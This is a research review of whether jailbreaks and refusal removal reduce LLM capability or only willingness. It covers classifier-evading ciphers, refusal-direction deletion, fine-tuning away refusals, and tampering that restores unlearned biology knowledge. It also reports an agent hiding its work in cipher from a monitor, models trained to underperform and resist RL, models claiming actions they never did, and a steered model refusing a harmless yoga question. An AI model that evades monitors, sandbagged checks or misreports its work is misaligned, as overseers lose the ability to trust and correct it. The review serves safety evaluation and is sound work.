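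The jailbreak that reduces capability least again deserves more attention than the average. One automated attack searches for text that gets past Anthropic's classifiers and leaves the question unchanged. On 25 harmful biology prompts, it evaded the classifiers between 92% and 100% of the time, depending on the model, yet Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort lost only 2% of its accuracy on the benchmarks. Versions of the attack that were better at evading the classifiers did not reduce accuracy more. Zhu and colleagues conclude that when developers argue that a leading model is safe, they should not count on jailbreaks making it less capable.

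Some jailbreaks can still greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions attacks that lowered a model's score on GPQA Diamond from 74% to as low as 32%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing on a test with four options.

Jailbreaks lowered scores more on tasks that need reasoning than on tasks that need recall. Zhu and colleagues ranked the benchmarks by how much reasoning before answering improves a model's normal score. The improvement is about 1 percentage point for WMDP Bio and 25 for GPQA Diamond. Averaged over all the models, the loss from jailbreaking was 12.0% on WMDP Bio and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond. The pattern was strong for the more capable models and absent for Haiku 4.5, which often failed to decode the question and so could not reason about it. The researchers call the pattern suggestive because they used only five benchmarks,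 which also differ in length and subject.

This is consistent with what Nikolić and colleagues found, that jailbreaks did not reduce accuracy more on harder mathematics problems, because all of their problems required reasoning and differed only in difficulty.

This experiment measures what jailbreaks do to a model, but it cannot show whether safety training had already destroyed some dangerous knowledge. Its baseline is the model's performance on harmless questions after safety training, which would not reveal such a loss. Determining what refusal training did to the model requires other evidence.

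### Why the two papers disagree about model strength

Nikolić and colleagues found that larger models lost as much capability as smaller ones when jailbroken, while Zhu and colleagues found that stronger models lost much less, and both findings may be right.

The two studies tested models in different ranges of ability. On biology questions from WMDP, baseline accuracy was 82.8% for the largest Llama model and 82.2% for Haiku 4.5, the weakest Claude model. The comparison is rough because the prompts and question samples differed, but one study's range seems to end about where the other's begins. The jailbreak tax could stay flat up to that level of ability and fall above it.

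The attacks also differed. Most of the jailbreaks in the Anthropic study are ciphers, which preserve the whole question for any model that can decode it. The attacks that reduced the Llama models' performance most used another language model to rewrite the prompt. If the rewrite drops a number from a mathematics problem, the model will get it wrong however good it is at mathematics. In some versions of the test, Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model not to change the question itself, which should have helped but may not have been enough.

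Finally, the two studies count failures differently. Nikolić and colleagues leave out questions that got no answer, whereas Zhu and colleagues count every question. Suppose a weak model can't decode half the questions and gives no usable answer to them, but does as well as ever on the rest. It has a tax of zero by the first method and a loss of 50% by the second. A stronger model that decodes everything would show a large improvement by the second method and none by the first.

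Running the rewriting attacks on Opus 4.6 would help settle which of these differences matters most. Until then, the Anthropic results seem the better guide to current models because the models tested are closer to them in ability, though the results cover only one model family.

### What multiple-choice tests leave out

Guessing gets about a quarter of the answers right on a test with four options, so comparing raw scores understates the loss. Haiku 4.5's score on WMDP Bio fell from 82.2% to 55.1%, a loss of 33%. Counting only the points above the 25% expected from guessing, its score fell from 57.2 to 30.1, a loss of 47%. For Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort, the same correction only raises the loss from about 2% to about 3%.

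The multiple-choice options also give the model a hint. In five of the ten prompting methods that Zhu and colleagues used, the model reasoned about the disguised question before seeing the possible answers in plain text. A model that had only half understood the question might then recognise the right answer. Real attackers don't have the right answer, so they can't offer it as one of four choices.

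Then there is length. A multiple-choice question needs one right answer, but a dangerous procedure may need many right steps in a row. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model normally gets each one right 95% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, it will complete the task about 60% of the time. If a jailbreak lowers the figure to 92% per step, a loss of just 3%, the model will complete the task about 43% of the time, which is a loss of 27%. (These numbers are invented.)

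Zhu and colleagues have preliminary evidence on longer tasks. They gave open-ended biology research tasks to an agent that could search the web and delegate work to other agents. The model was a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6, so any loss had to come from the jailbreak rather than from reluctance. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Under nine jailbreaks, it lost an average of 40% of that score, which brought it down to about 35%. On the multiple-choice questions, Opus 4.6 lost only 8 to 15%.

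The 40% figure is uncertain, because each jailbreak was tested on only 30 tasks and the losses ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%. The setup also made the agent's job harder than the task alone would. Without further prompting, the agent decoded the disguised instructions once and then worked in plain language, where a monitor would have caught it. The researchers therefore pushed it to keep its work in cipher throughout, and it only partly complied. Some of the loss presumably came from having to hide from a monitor while doing research, but the jailbreaks that involved no cipher also had double-digit losses, so hiding can't explain all of it. The attack that had lowered multiple-choice scores so little did much worse here, apparently because it interfered with the agent's instructions. The researchers think it would do better if an attacker adapted it to agents.

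An earlier study, *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), found little loss in agents. It used 110 malicious tasks, each requiring several simulated tools, and a harmless counterpart for each. It tested one jailbreak, written in plain language. A jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the malicious tasks it did not refuse and 82% on the harmless counterparts. GPT-4o scored 84.2% and 89.9%. But these tasks were deliberately easy, such as finding a supplier and sending an email, and the agent didn't have to hide anything. Together, the two results suggest that a jailbroken agent keeps its basic skills but loses more capability when the work is difficult or has to be disguised.

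Andriushchenko and colleagues also noticed that GPT-4o would sometimes carry out a malicious task in a harmless way, for example by posting a message that discouraged self-harm when the instructions were to encourage it. This lowers the score and looks like a loss of ability, but the model could obviously have written the harmful message. Part of any loss measured this way may therefore be leftover reluctance.

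The largest limitation of these tests is that nearly all of them use harmless questions, with good reason, since nobody wants to publish correct answers to questions about making biological weapons. Zhu and colleagues explicitly assume that the results carry over to harmful requests.

### Removing the refusals instead

A second method, which uses no jailbreaks, is to remove a model's refusals and compare the modified model with the original. The modified model needs no disguise or cover story in the prompt that could interfere with its answers. Outsiders can do this only with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and change.

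Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, applied the method to two families of open-weight models on behalf of FAR.AI. They estimate what they call effective dangerous capability with a product:

$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}$$

Accuracy is the share of harmless WMDP questions the model answers correctly, and compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests it complies with. The safety gap is the product of accuracy and compliance after the refusals are removed, minus the same product before.

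The table shows the researchers' biology results for Meta's Llama 3 models. For these tests, they removed the refusals with brief further training on 51 examples. The products and gaps are calculated from their published scores.

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy: before → after | Compliance: before → after | Product: before → after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57% → 57% | 2% → 58% | 1% → 33% | 32 points |
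| 3 billion | 66% → 67% | 3% → 70% | 2% → 47% | 45 points |
| 8 billion | 73% → 73% | 0% → 73% | 0% → 53% | 53 points |
| 70 billion | 82% → 82% | 18% → 78% | 15% → 64% | 49 points |
| 405 billion | 85% → 85% | 3% → 80% | 3% → 68% | 65 points |

Accuracy barely changes while compliance rises enormously, as one would expect if refusal training changes a model's propensity but not its capability. The largest model's 85% score also shows that it knows a good deal about subjects related to biological weapons, but not that it knows the most dangerous details, which the questions avoid. If Meta had removed those details from the model's knowledge, its accuracy on these questions could be the same. Detecting the removal would take tests designed to find a missing capability.

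The gap grows with model size, apart from a dip at 70 billion parameters, where the original model was already complying with 18% of dangerous requests. Dombrowski and colleagues infer that larger models pose greater risks once someone removes their safeguards. That seems right, but greater knowledge accounts for only part of the growth. Between the smallest model and the largest, the product of accuracy and compliance after removal roughly doubled, from 33% to 68%, with accuracy rising by a factor of about 1.5 and compliance by about 1.4. The rise in compliance means that the retraining removed refusals more effectively from the larger model.

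The gap also grows in the other family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but mostly because the larger model was better at refusing in the first place. With 1.5 billion parameters, the original model complied with 75% of the dangerous biology requests, so there were few refusals to remove, and removing them by editing the network directly gave a gap of about 10 points. With 72 billion, the original complied with only 21%, and the same method gave a gap of about 65 points. The product after removal rose only from about 60% to 82%. A large safety gap can therefore mean that a model is very dangerous without its safeguards, that its safeguards work well until somebody removes them, or both.

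Multiplying the two numbers also assumes that a model which agrees to a dangerous request will answer it about as accurately as it answers a harmless test question. If models are less accurate on dangerous requests, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge they may be, the product is too high. Guessing also inflates the product, since a model that knew nothing but complied with every request would still have an effective dangerous capability of 25%.

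Removing refusals can itself damage a model, and multiple-choice accuracy does not always detect the damage. After retraining on the 51 examples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model still scored 73% on the biology questions, but the quality score for its written answers to harmless trivia questions fell from 93% to 70%. The largest model's quality score fell only from 97% to 92%. Editing the network directly did less damage to the 8-billion-parameter model, raising its compliance from 0% to 98% while lowering answer quality by one point. This is possible because refusal seems to depend on a small, separable part of the model's internal activity.

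## Checking what refusal training changes inside a model

If refusal and knowledge are separate inside a network, the network still encodes the dangerous knowledge after refusal training, and a distinct signal determines whether the network uses that knowledge in its answers. Changing the signal would change the model's behaviour but not its knowledge. If refusal training had overwritten the knowledge instead, changing the signal could not restore it.

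Researchers can check fairly directly what refusal training changes in open-weight models, because they can read and alter the network's internal activity. With closed models they have to infer the changes from behaviour, as they did in the first explanations of jailbreaks.

### Two explanations from 2023

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why jailbreaks work. The first, "competing objectives", is that developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. The second, "mismatched generalization", is that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does, so a model can understand and answer some requests that it has never learned to refuse.

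The test of the first idea compared jailbreaks with near-copies that lacked the element thought to make them work. One jailbreak told the model to begin its answer with an eager opening, and it worked on GPT-4 for seven of 32 harmful requests (22%). With a neutral greeting as the opening, it worked for two (6%). Given these small counts, and because neither version worked on Anthropic's Claude v1.3, this is weak evidence on its own.

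When Wei and colleagues encoded the requests, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of them. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to only 3%, mostly because it could not understand the encoding. These results are evidence of mismatched generalization, because GPT-4 had learned to read the encoded text but its refusals had not extended to it.

Both explanations assume that the capability is still there after safety training, but the experiments did not test this. Wei and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it was on topic, without scoring its accuracy. They acknowledged that they could confirm their ideas only indirectly because they had no access to the models' internals. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two explanations a hypothesis. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*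 (2026) offers further support for mismatched generalization by combining attacks that a model can resist individually.

### A direction for refusal

As a network processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Just as two numbers give a point on a map, the several thousand numbers in an activation give a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. Activations for harmful requests tend to gather in one region of that space and those for harmless requests in another, and the line from the centre of one group to the centre of the other gives a direction. Researchers can measure how far an activation lies along this direction, and can raise or lower that number.

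In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and in each they found a single direction in the model's internal activity that controls refusal. When they erased the activity along this direction, the models largely stopped refusing harmful instructions. When they increased it, the models refused harmless ones, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous". Together, the two tests show that the direction affects refusal and isn't merely correlated with it. Erasing it barely changed the models' scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics.

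In one small model, they also took a jailbreak, a string of text that defeats refusals, and attached it to harmful requests. Activity along this direction fell to about the level of a harmless request, while random text of the same length had no such effect. The jailbreak and the researchers' own edits therefore seem to have acted on the same signal, although they tested only one string in one model.

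Later work found that refusal doesn't depend on a single direction. The original results had hinted at this, because the edited Llama 2 models often still refused when given their standard prompt, which includes safety guidelines. The largest gave harmful answers to 4.4% of test requests with the prompt and 62.9% without it, so something besides the erased direction could still produce refusals. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) then found regions of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions, in every model it tested.

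Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 sets of prompts that a model might decline, including dangerous requests, incomplete questions and requests for things a language model cannot do. Each set had its own direction in the model's activations. The typical similarity between two directions was 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Yet pushing a model along any of the 11 had nearly the same effect, making it refuse more requests of every kind. The choice of direction mostly affected the wording and style of the refusal.

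Erasing was more selective. When Joad and colleagues erased the direction for dangerous requests, refusals of those requests collapsed, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the prompts that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. Models therefore rely on partly different internal signals when they refuse to help with a weapon and when they reply that they can't book a flight, even if both replies begin with the same apology.

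Removing the direction may also be getting less effective at suppressing refusal. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) reports that several newer model families, though not all, retain more of their refusal behavior after the removal than their predecessors did.

### The first few words of an answer

Refusal training could also be separate from knowledge in the sense that it mostly changes how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, studied Llama 2 and Gemma, an open Google model, on 330 harmful instructions. The trained models began their answers with one of a few stock phrases, such as "I cannot", about 96% of the time.

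Those opening phrases account for much of the refusal behavior. The base version of Llama 2, which has had no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers made its answers begin with an apology and "but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. The base model had already learned from pretraining that text beginning with a refusal usually continues as one.

To see where training had changed the models, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers that another model had written and compared the trained model's predictions with the base model's, token by token:

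$$D_k = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the answer up to but not including token $k$, and each $\pi$ gives a model's probabilities for the next token. The KL divergence $D_k$ is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions diverge. $D_k$ was much higher for the first few tokens than for the rest. Accordingly, once a harmful answer was under way, the trained models tended to continue it. The chance of a harmful result rose from near zero to more than 50% as the harmful beginning got longer.

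This pattern probably comes from how training works. In reinforcement learning, developers score answers that the model itself writes. Once the model reliably opens with an apology, it rarely produces a harmful beginning, so training has little harmful text to correct later in the answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this account, in which training changes only the first few tokens because the model already tends to continue as it started.

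Later tokens are better evidence about capability than early ones. In the middle of the answer, where the details are, the trained model's predictions differed little from the base model's. If refusal training had erased knowledge of how to do something harmful, they should have differed more there. But this measurement is an average over answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it could easily miss the loss of a few expert details, and it would certainly miss the loss of details that those answers never contained.

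Shallow training is common but not inevitable. Qi and colleagues made the effect deeper by training on examples that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of a model's training examples. This suppressed harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did. In October 2026, *ShallowDefend* still described current safety training as shallow. Its method has the model assess the request before answering, which spreads the effect of training across the assessment.

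Deeper training would make jailbreaks harder without necessarily removing any knowledge. But the trained model's predictions would then differ from the base model's throughout the answer, and researchers could not tell from that difference alone whether the trained model had forgotten the details or was only less likely to write them.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues said they did not know what their direction represented. It might represent refusal itself, or something like "harm" or "danger" that leads to refusal. If it represented harm, erasing it might make a model comply because the model no longer recognised the request as harmful.

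Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that chat models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether they will refuse it. In a chat model, a few formatting tokens follow the user's request and mark where the reply should start. Activations at the last token of the request clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to accept it, while activations at the last formatting token clustered by whether the model was about to refuse.

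Pushing a model along either the harm direction or the refusal direction makes it refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone cannot distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to harmless requests, asking the model to reply "Certainly" or "No" to whether the prompt could cause harm. Pushing along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", as if the model now classified the request as harmful, while pushing along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

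A commenter on the forum version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* pointed out that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may just make the model produce the words that usually express a refusal, and they left open whether models have any deeper representation of declining. This weakens the claim to have found a representation of refusal itself, but not the finding that the model's judgement of harm is separate from the refusal direction.

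Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal and left the harm signal high. Retraining that reversed the models' refusals also had little effect on the harm signal. Zhao and colleagues could also use the harm signal to detect jailbreaks. In Qwen2, it identified 75% of the jailbreaks that relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for the classifier Llama Guard 3. The network still contained the information that a request was harmful while complying with it.

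Other jailbreaks interfere with the model's recognition of harm. *HARC* (2026) found that different classes of attack suppress either the refusal direction or the harm direction before the model has written anything. Better recognition might therefore help against some jailbreaks, as Barak's argument implies, but it would help less against those that leave recognition intact. A model that fails to recognize harm at first may still recognize it later, since *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that internal signs of harm become clearer as a model writes more of a harmful answer.

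*Knowing without Acting* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that recognition and refusal are closely entangled in a network's early layers and separate only in the deeper ones, and that how they separate differs between model families.

### Three ways to make a model comply

If refusal, recognition and general ability are separable, it should be possible to change one without changing the others. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) made three altered versions each of a Qwen model and a Llama model. They trained the first version to imitate harmful answers, rewarded the second for complying with harmful requests, and deleted the refusal direction from the third. All six scored near the maximum for harmful compliance, but the three versions differed in almost everything else.

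The rewarded models could still identify harmful requests. When the researchers asked whether a request broke safety policy and whether a safe assistant should refuse it, these models answered much as the originals had, but they complied when given the same request directly. This is a very clear case of a changed propensity, because neither ignorance nor a failure to recognise harm can explain the compliance.

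The models trained by imitation largely lost the ability to make these judgements. Their general ability also declined, with average scores on five common benchmarks falling by about 18 percentage points for Llama and about 3 for Qwen. Putting the refusal direction back restored much of the refusal in the models that had lost only that direction, restored it only partly in the rewarded models, and had essentially no effect on the models trained by imitation.

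Kabir and Tiganj also tried reminding the altered models to consider safety before answering. On a five-point scale of harmfulness, the rewarded Qwen model dropped from 5.0 to 1.0, while the Qwen model trained only by imitation dropped from 4.8 to 4.1. Kabir and Tiganj take this as a sign that the rewarded models' retained knowledge of harm can still affect what they do. But the reminder worked about equally well on both Llama models. In the revised figures, the rewarded version fell to 2.7 and the version trained by imitation to 2.5.

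The models rewarded for compliance also claimed to have completed actions they couldn't take, and they made up information about things that don't exist. The reward had made them more willing to attempt tasks but no more able to do them.

### Safety features that a jailbreak suppresses

Directions summarise the activity of a whole layer. More recent work breaks that activity down into many thousands of "features", each tending to respond to a particular kind of content. On any one prompt, about 99% of them are inactive, and researchers usually ignore those. Swain and Dutta (2026) argue in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* that this is a mistake, since a feature can be inactive either because the prompt contains nothing it responds to or because other features are suppressing it.

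The study covered five models with up to 8 billion parameters. Switching off a single safety feature could turn as many as 82.5% of the tested refusals into compliance. The study then compared refused requests with jailbroken versions that reframed the same request, for example as fiction. In the jailbroken versions, suppression of the method's top-ranked features by other features rose two- to fourfold, and the top-ranked features' activity fell by as much as 80%. But of ten features tracked in Qwen3-8B, six became less active under the jailbreaks and four became more active.

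A change in framing alters many things at once, so Swain and Dutta also left the prompt alone and strengthened only the features that do the suppressing. Raising these features to eight times their normal strength turned 29% of refusals into compliance, compared with 5% when they strengthened random features. However, restoring one suppressed feature under a jailbreak rarely brought the refusal back. Refusal seems to depend on several features together, so losing even one can prevent it, and restoring it takes more than one.

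This supports the view that a jailbreak can work by disabling refusal, without giving the model any new ability. It does not show that the ability is good, since an automated judge assessed only whether each answer was harmful and compliant. Two of the five models were base models, which sometimes refuse even without refusal training. Some of the components of refusal must therefore come from pretraining, and refusal training makes the model use them more.

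### Side effects of removing refusals

Refusal involves several directions and many features in a network, and removing it often changes other things, so it is hard to argue that refusal is a single part that can be removed cleanly. One might object that if refusal and ability were separate, removing refusal would have no effect on ability.

The side effects of removing refusals depend heavily on the method. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) tested two methods on six models, further training and deleting the refusal direction. Further training lowered scores on general tasks by an average of 13.4%, compared with 2.2% for deletion. When the models summarised long conversations, further training raised the share of summaries with factual errors by an average of 41 percentage points, while deletion slightly reduced it.

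Most of the damage from further training presumably came from the training itself, which consisted almost entirely of harmless book text and had little to do with refusal. If losing refusals had caused the damage, both methods should have done similar amounts. Deletion reduced refusals by an average of 74% in ordinary chat models but only 29% in models that reason at length before answering, so the evidence for a separable refusal signal is weaker for reasoning models.

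Even deleting the refusal direction has effects that ability tests do not detect. Arditi and colleagues found that it consistently lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by 1 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. They suggest this is because the questions, which cover conspiracies and stereotypes, are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

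That explanation cannot account for the results in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026). Fafuła had models predict whether 60 Warsaw shares would rise or fall each week, a task that no model ever refused. Versions without the refusal direction predicted a rise more often than the originals did, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. They also used fewer words expressing doubt, though their stated confidence fell very slightly in Gemma and rose in Qwen. None of the models had any skill at the task, with or without the refusal direction. Removing it did not change how well Qwen followed the instructions, and made Gemma only slightly worse at following them.

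*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes from work of this kind that finding localised components for refusal supports the idea that some refusal behaviour is modular, but does not show that safety as a whole is a filter added to an otherwise unchanged model. That seems right, and it rules out the crudest version of the claim that safety training changes only propensity. The argument from jailbreaks depends only on the weaker claim that a model can lose its refusals and keep most of its ability. Deletion achieves this in several model families, even if other methods damage the model.

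The side effects Fafuła found are also mostly changes in inclination, such as greater optimism, rather than losses of skill. A model stripped of its refusals may therefore be a fair guide to what the original can do, but a worse guide to what it would do.

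## Telling a hidden capability from a missing one

Refusal training isn't designed to remove knowledge, so models unsurprisingly keep most of theirs when researchers remove the refusals. Some people make the broader claim that no form of safety training affects capability. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports the view that safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. A test of the broader claim should examine methods designed to remove dangerous knowledge.

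Developers try to keep a model from knowing about a subject in two main ways. In unlearning, they train a finished model to lose what it knows about the subject, but this mostly hides the knowledge. In data filtering, they remove the subject from the training text so that the model never learns it, which does seem to work, at least in small models. So the claim that safety training changes only what models are inclined to do, not what they can do, is false if "safety training" includes choosing what a model learns.

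### How unlearning works

The developer starts with a "forget set" of text on the unwanted subject, such as papers on dangerous biology, and a "retain set" of ordinary text that the model should still handle well. Further training then changes how the network processes the forget set while keeping its processing of the retain set the same.

One common method, random misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's activations on text from the forget set towards a random vector and penalises any change to its activations on text from the retain set. Another method, representation rerouting or "circuit breaking", pushes the activations for harmful text until they are perpendicular to the original ones.

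The developer then checks that the model does badly on questions about the unwanted subject and about as well as before on everything else. However, a model that still has the knowledge but can no longer retrieve it will pass this check as easily as one that has lost it.

### Eight methods against eleven attacks

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used eight unlearning methods to try to remove knowledge of weapons-relevant biology from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They measured this knowledge with the WMDP Bio benchmark. They saved eight versions of the model during each method's training and added one published model, for a total of 65.

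They then tried to get the knowledge back with 11 attacks. In five, they searched for a prompt that would recover it. In the other six, they altered the model by changing its activations, deleting some of its weights or briefly training it further.

The table shows the original model and the best version from each of four methods. Guessing would score 25% on the biology questions. The last column shows scores for long written answers, from 0 to 1.

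| Model | Biology score | After the best prompt attack | After the best attack on the model itself | Quality of long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Erasure of language memory (ELM) | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

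A failed jailbreak is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Someone who tested the rerouted model only with prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone, because the best prompt raised its score by just two points, but altering the model brought the score back to 66%. The four methods left out of the table ended up between 64% and 67%.

None of the eight methods withstood every attack. TAR came closest, but the model it produced often struggled to write fluently, so it was of little use to attackers or anyone else.

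Retraining also restored the lost scores quickly. Che and colleagues recovered more than 30 percentage points for every method that had left the model usable, using at most 16 steps of retraining and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples recovered more than 25 points.

The retraining used 128 examples, far too few to teach the models the answers to a test with more than a thousand questions, even though many of the examples came from biology papers. Clever guessing can't explain the recovery either. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this benchmark, while the retrained models (TAR aside) reached 57% to 71%.

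These results all come from one fairly small model, and each method used only 1,600 short training passages about the unwanted subject. More thorough unlearning might remove more of the knowledge. Still, the experiment was a fair test of whether these methods could remove it, and they mostly made it harder to access instead.

### Leaving the subject out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried filtering the training data instead. They had a language model list key terms from about 24,000 documents on dangerous biology. A program then flagged every training document that contained at least two of those terms, about 8% of the total.

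The strict filter removed every flagged document. The milder one did the same for most of the training, but in the final phase the researchers used a classifier to screen the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filters.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, but they scored close to chance on dangerous biology when they couldn't compare the possible answers side by side.

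To test whether the knowledge was missing, O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models for another 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about dangerous biology. The models improved but still performed well below the unfiltered model. The unlearned models that Che and colleagues tested had needed 16 steps of retraining to recover.

In a second, even more informative experiment, the researchers retrained the models on WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia articles that has little to do with the filtered subject. The models that had gone through circuit breaking quickly regained their knowledge of dangerous biology, which they could hardly have learned from WikiText, while the filtered models gained none.

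These results are impressive, but they show resistance only to a limited amount of retraining. The retraining text was about 0.06% as long as the pretraining text, and each run took 17 hours on two graphics processors. A serious attacker could use much more text and computing power. The models were also weak by current standards, since the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one could answer about half of the benchmark questions correctly.

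### Facts supplied in the prompt

A model that lacks a fact may still be able to use it if the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions based on abstracts of scientific papers. Once they put the relevant abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did well. Filtering had kept out the facts but not the ability to read a paper and apply it.

Models trained with circuit breaking, by contrast, tended to fail even when the prompt contained the answer, so the method seems to interfere with their ability to work with the subject at all. Combining it with filtering protected better than either method alone, but no combination held up when models were retrained and then asked questions with the abstract supplied.

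The researchers suggested at the time that this weakness might not matter much, because an attacker who can find the right paper can also read it. O'Brien (2026), in a forum post, no longer finds that reassuring, because agents can now do a great deal with material their users could find but not easily apply. O'Brien worries that the study painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering, and concludes that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models.

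In the same thread, a commenter asked whether a model could work out the missing facts from its general knowledge. A model that has never read about bombs may know enough chemistry and physics to design a compact device that releases a lot of energy at once. The 6.9-billion-parameter models were probably too weak to do this, so their failure is weak evidence about models that can do original research. A developer also couldn't easily prevent a model from reconstructing dangerous facts, because it would do so with the same reasoning that makes it useful.

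### Larger and finer filters

Filtering may become more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They tried removing whole documents and also removing individual medical words and phrases from otherwise acceptable documents.

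The measure of filtering's effect was how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. For the largest model, this was about one thirtieth of the original amount with document filtering and less than one seven-thousandth with token removal. Both gaps widened with model size. Document filtering presumably did less because much medical content appears in documents about other subjects.

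Results from a much larger model are less encouraging. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed hacking-related material from the training text and reinforcement-learning exercises but kept general coding skills. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the cuts.

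*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33.3%. So the filtered version still made about five sixths of the unfiltered version's improvement. Someone who is very good at writing and debugging software already has much of the skill needed to break it, and the same is probably true of models. Facts about particular viruses should be easier to separate from the rest of biology than hacking is from programming.

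This wasn't a clean test of filtering, however. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of K3 with much more post-training, so it started with whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. The comparison mostly shows what the additional training added.

### The retraining test

The contrast between unlearning and filtering suggests a practical way to tell a hidden capability from a missing one. Retrain the altered model until it matches one that nobody altered, then compare the cost with that of teaching the same skill to a similar model that never had it:

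$$R = \frac{T_{\text{restore}}}{T_{\text{teach}}}$$

Here $T_{\text{restore}}$ is the amount of training needed to restore the skill, and $T_{\text{teach}}$ is the amount needed to teach it from scratch. An $R$ close to 0 means the skill was hidden, and an $R$ close to 1 means it was missing. When the retraining data is unrelated to the subject, as with WikiText, testers don't need this comparison, because any knowledge that returns must already have been in the network.

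Refusal training clearly hides capabilities rather than removing them. Dombrowski and colleagues largely undid it in the biggest Llama 3 model with 51 examples, far too few to teach a model biology.

Rathi and Radford report results that allow a rough estimate of $R$ for unlearning. They retrained their 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical text until the models predicted it as well as one trained on unfiltered data. The model with medical documents filtered out of its training data needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the model unlearned with RMU, and the model with medical tokens removed from its training data needed 13 times as many. If the filtered models stand in for one that was never taught medicine, $R$ is about 0.67 using the first and 0.08 using the second.

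The estimate of 0.67, which would mean that most of the knowledge was missing, is probably much too high. The model trained on filtered documents had picked up some medicine anyway, and this head start made $T_{\text{teach}}$ too small. Removing tokens leaves a model closer to real ignorance, so 0.08 seems the better figure. The unlearned model's errors also fell steeply almost as soon as retraining began, while the filtered models improved gradually, which fits the lower estimate. Some of the retraining may have repaired damage from the unlearning, in which case even 0.08 is too high.

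The test is better at showing that a skill is hidden than that it is missing, since a skill may fail to return because the testers retrained the model badly. Rathi and Radford therefore chose, for each model, the learning rate that restored the skill in the fewest steps. *DETER* (2026), which tries to make later retraining harder by using the forbidden data during pretraining, adopts the same procedure. Models trained to underperform can complicate such tests. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that these models could resist reinforcement learning meant to bring out a skill, although training on worked examples quickly recovered it.

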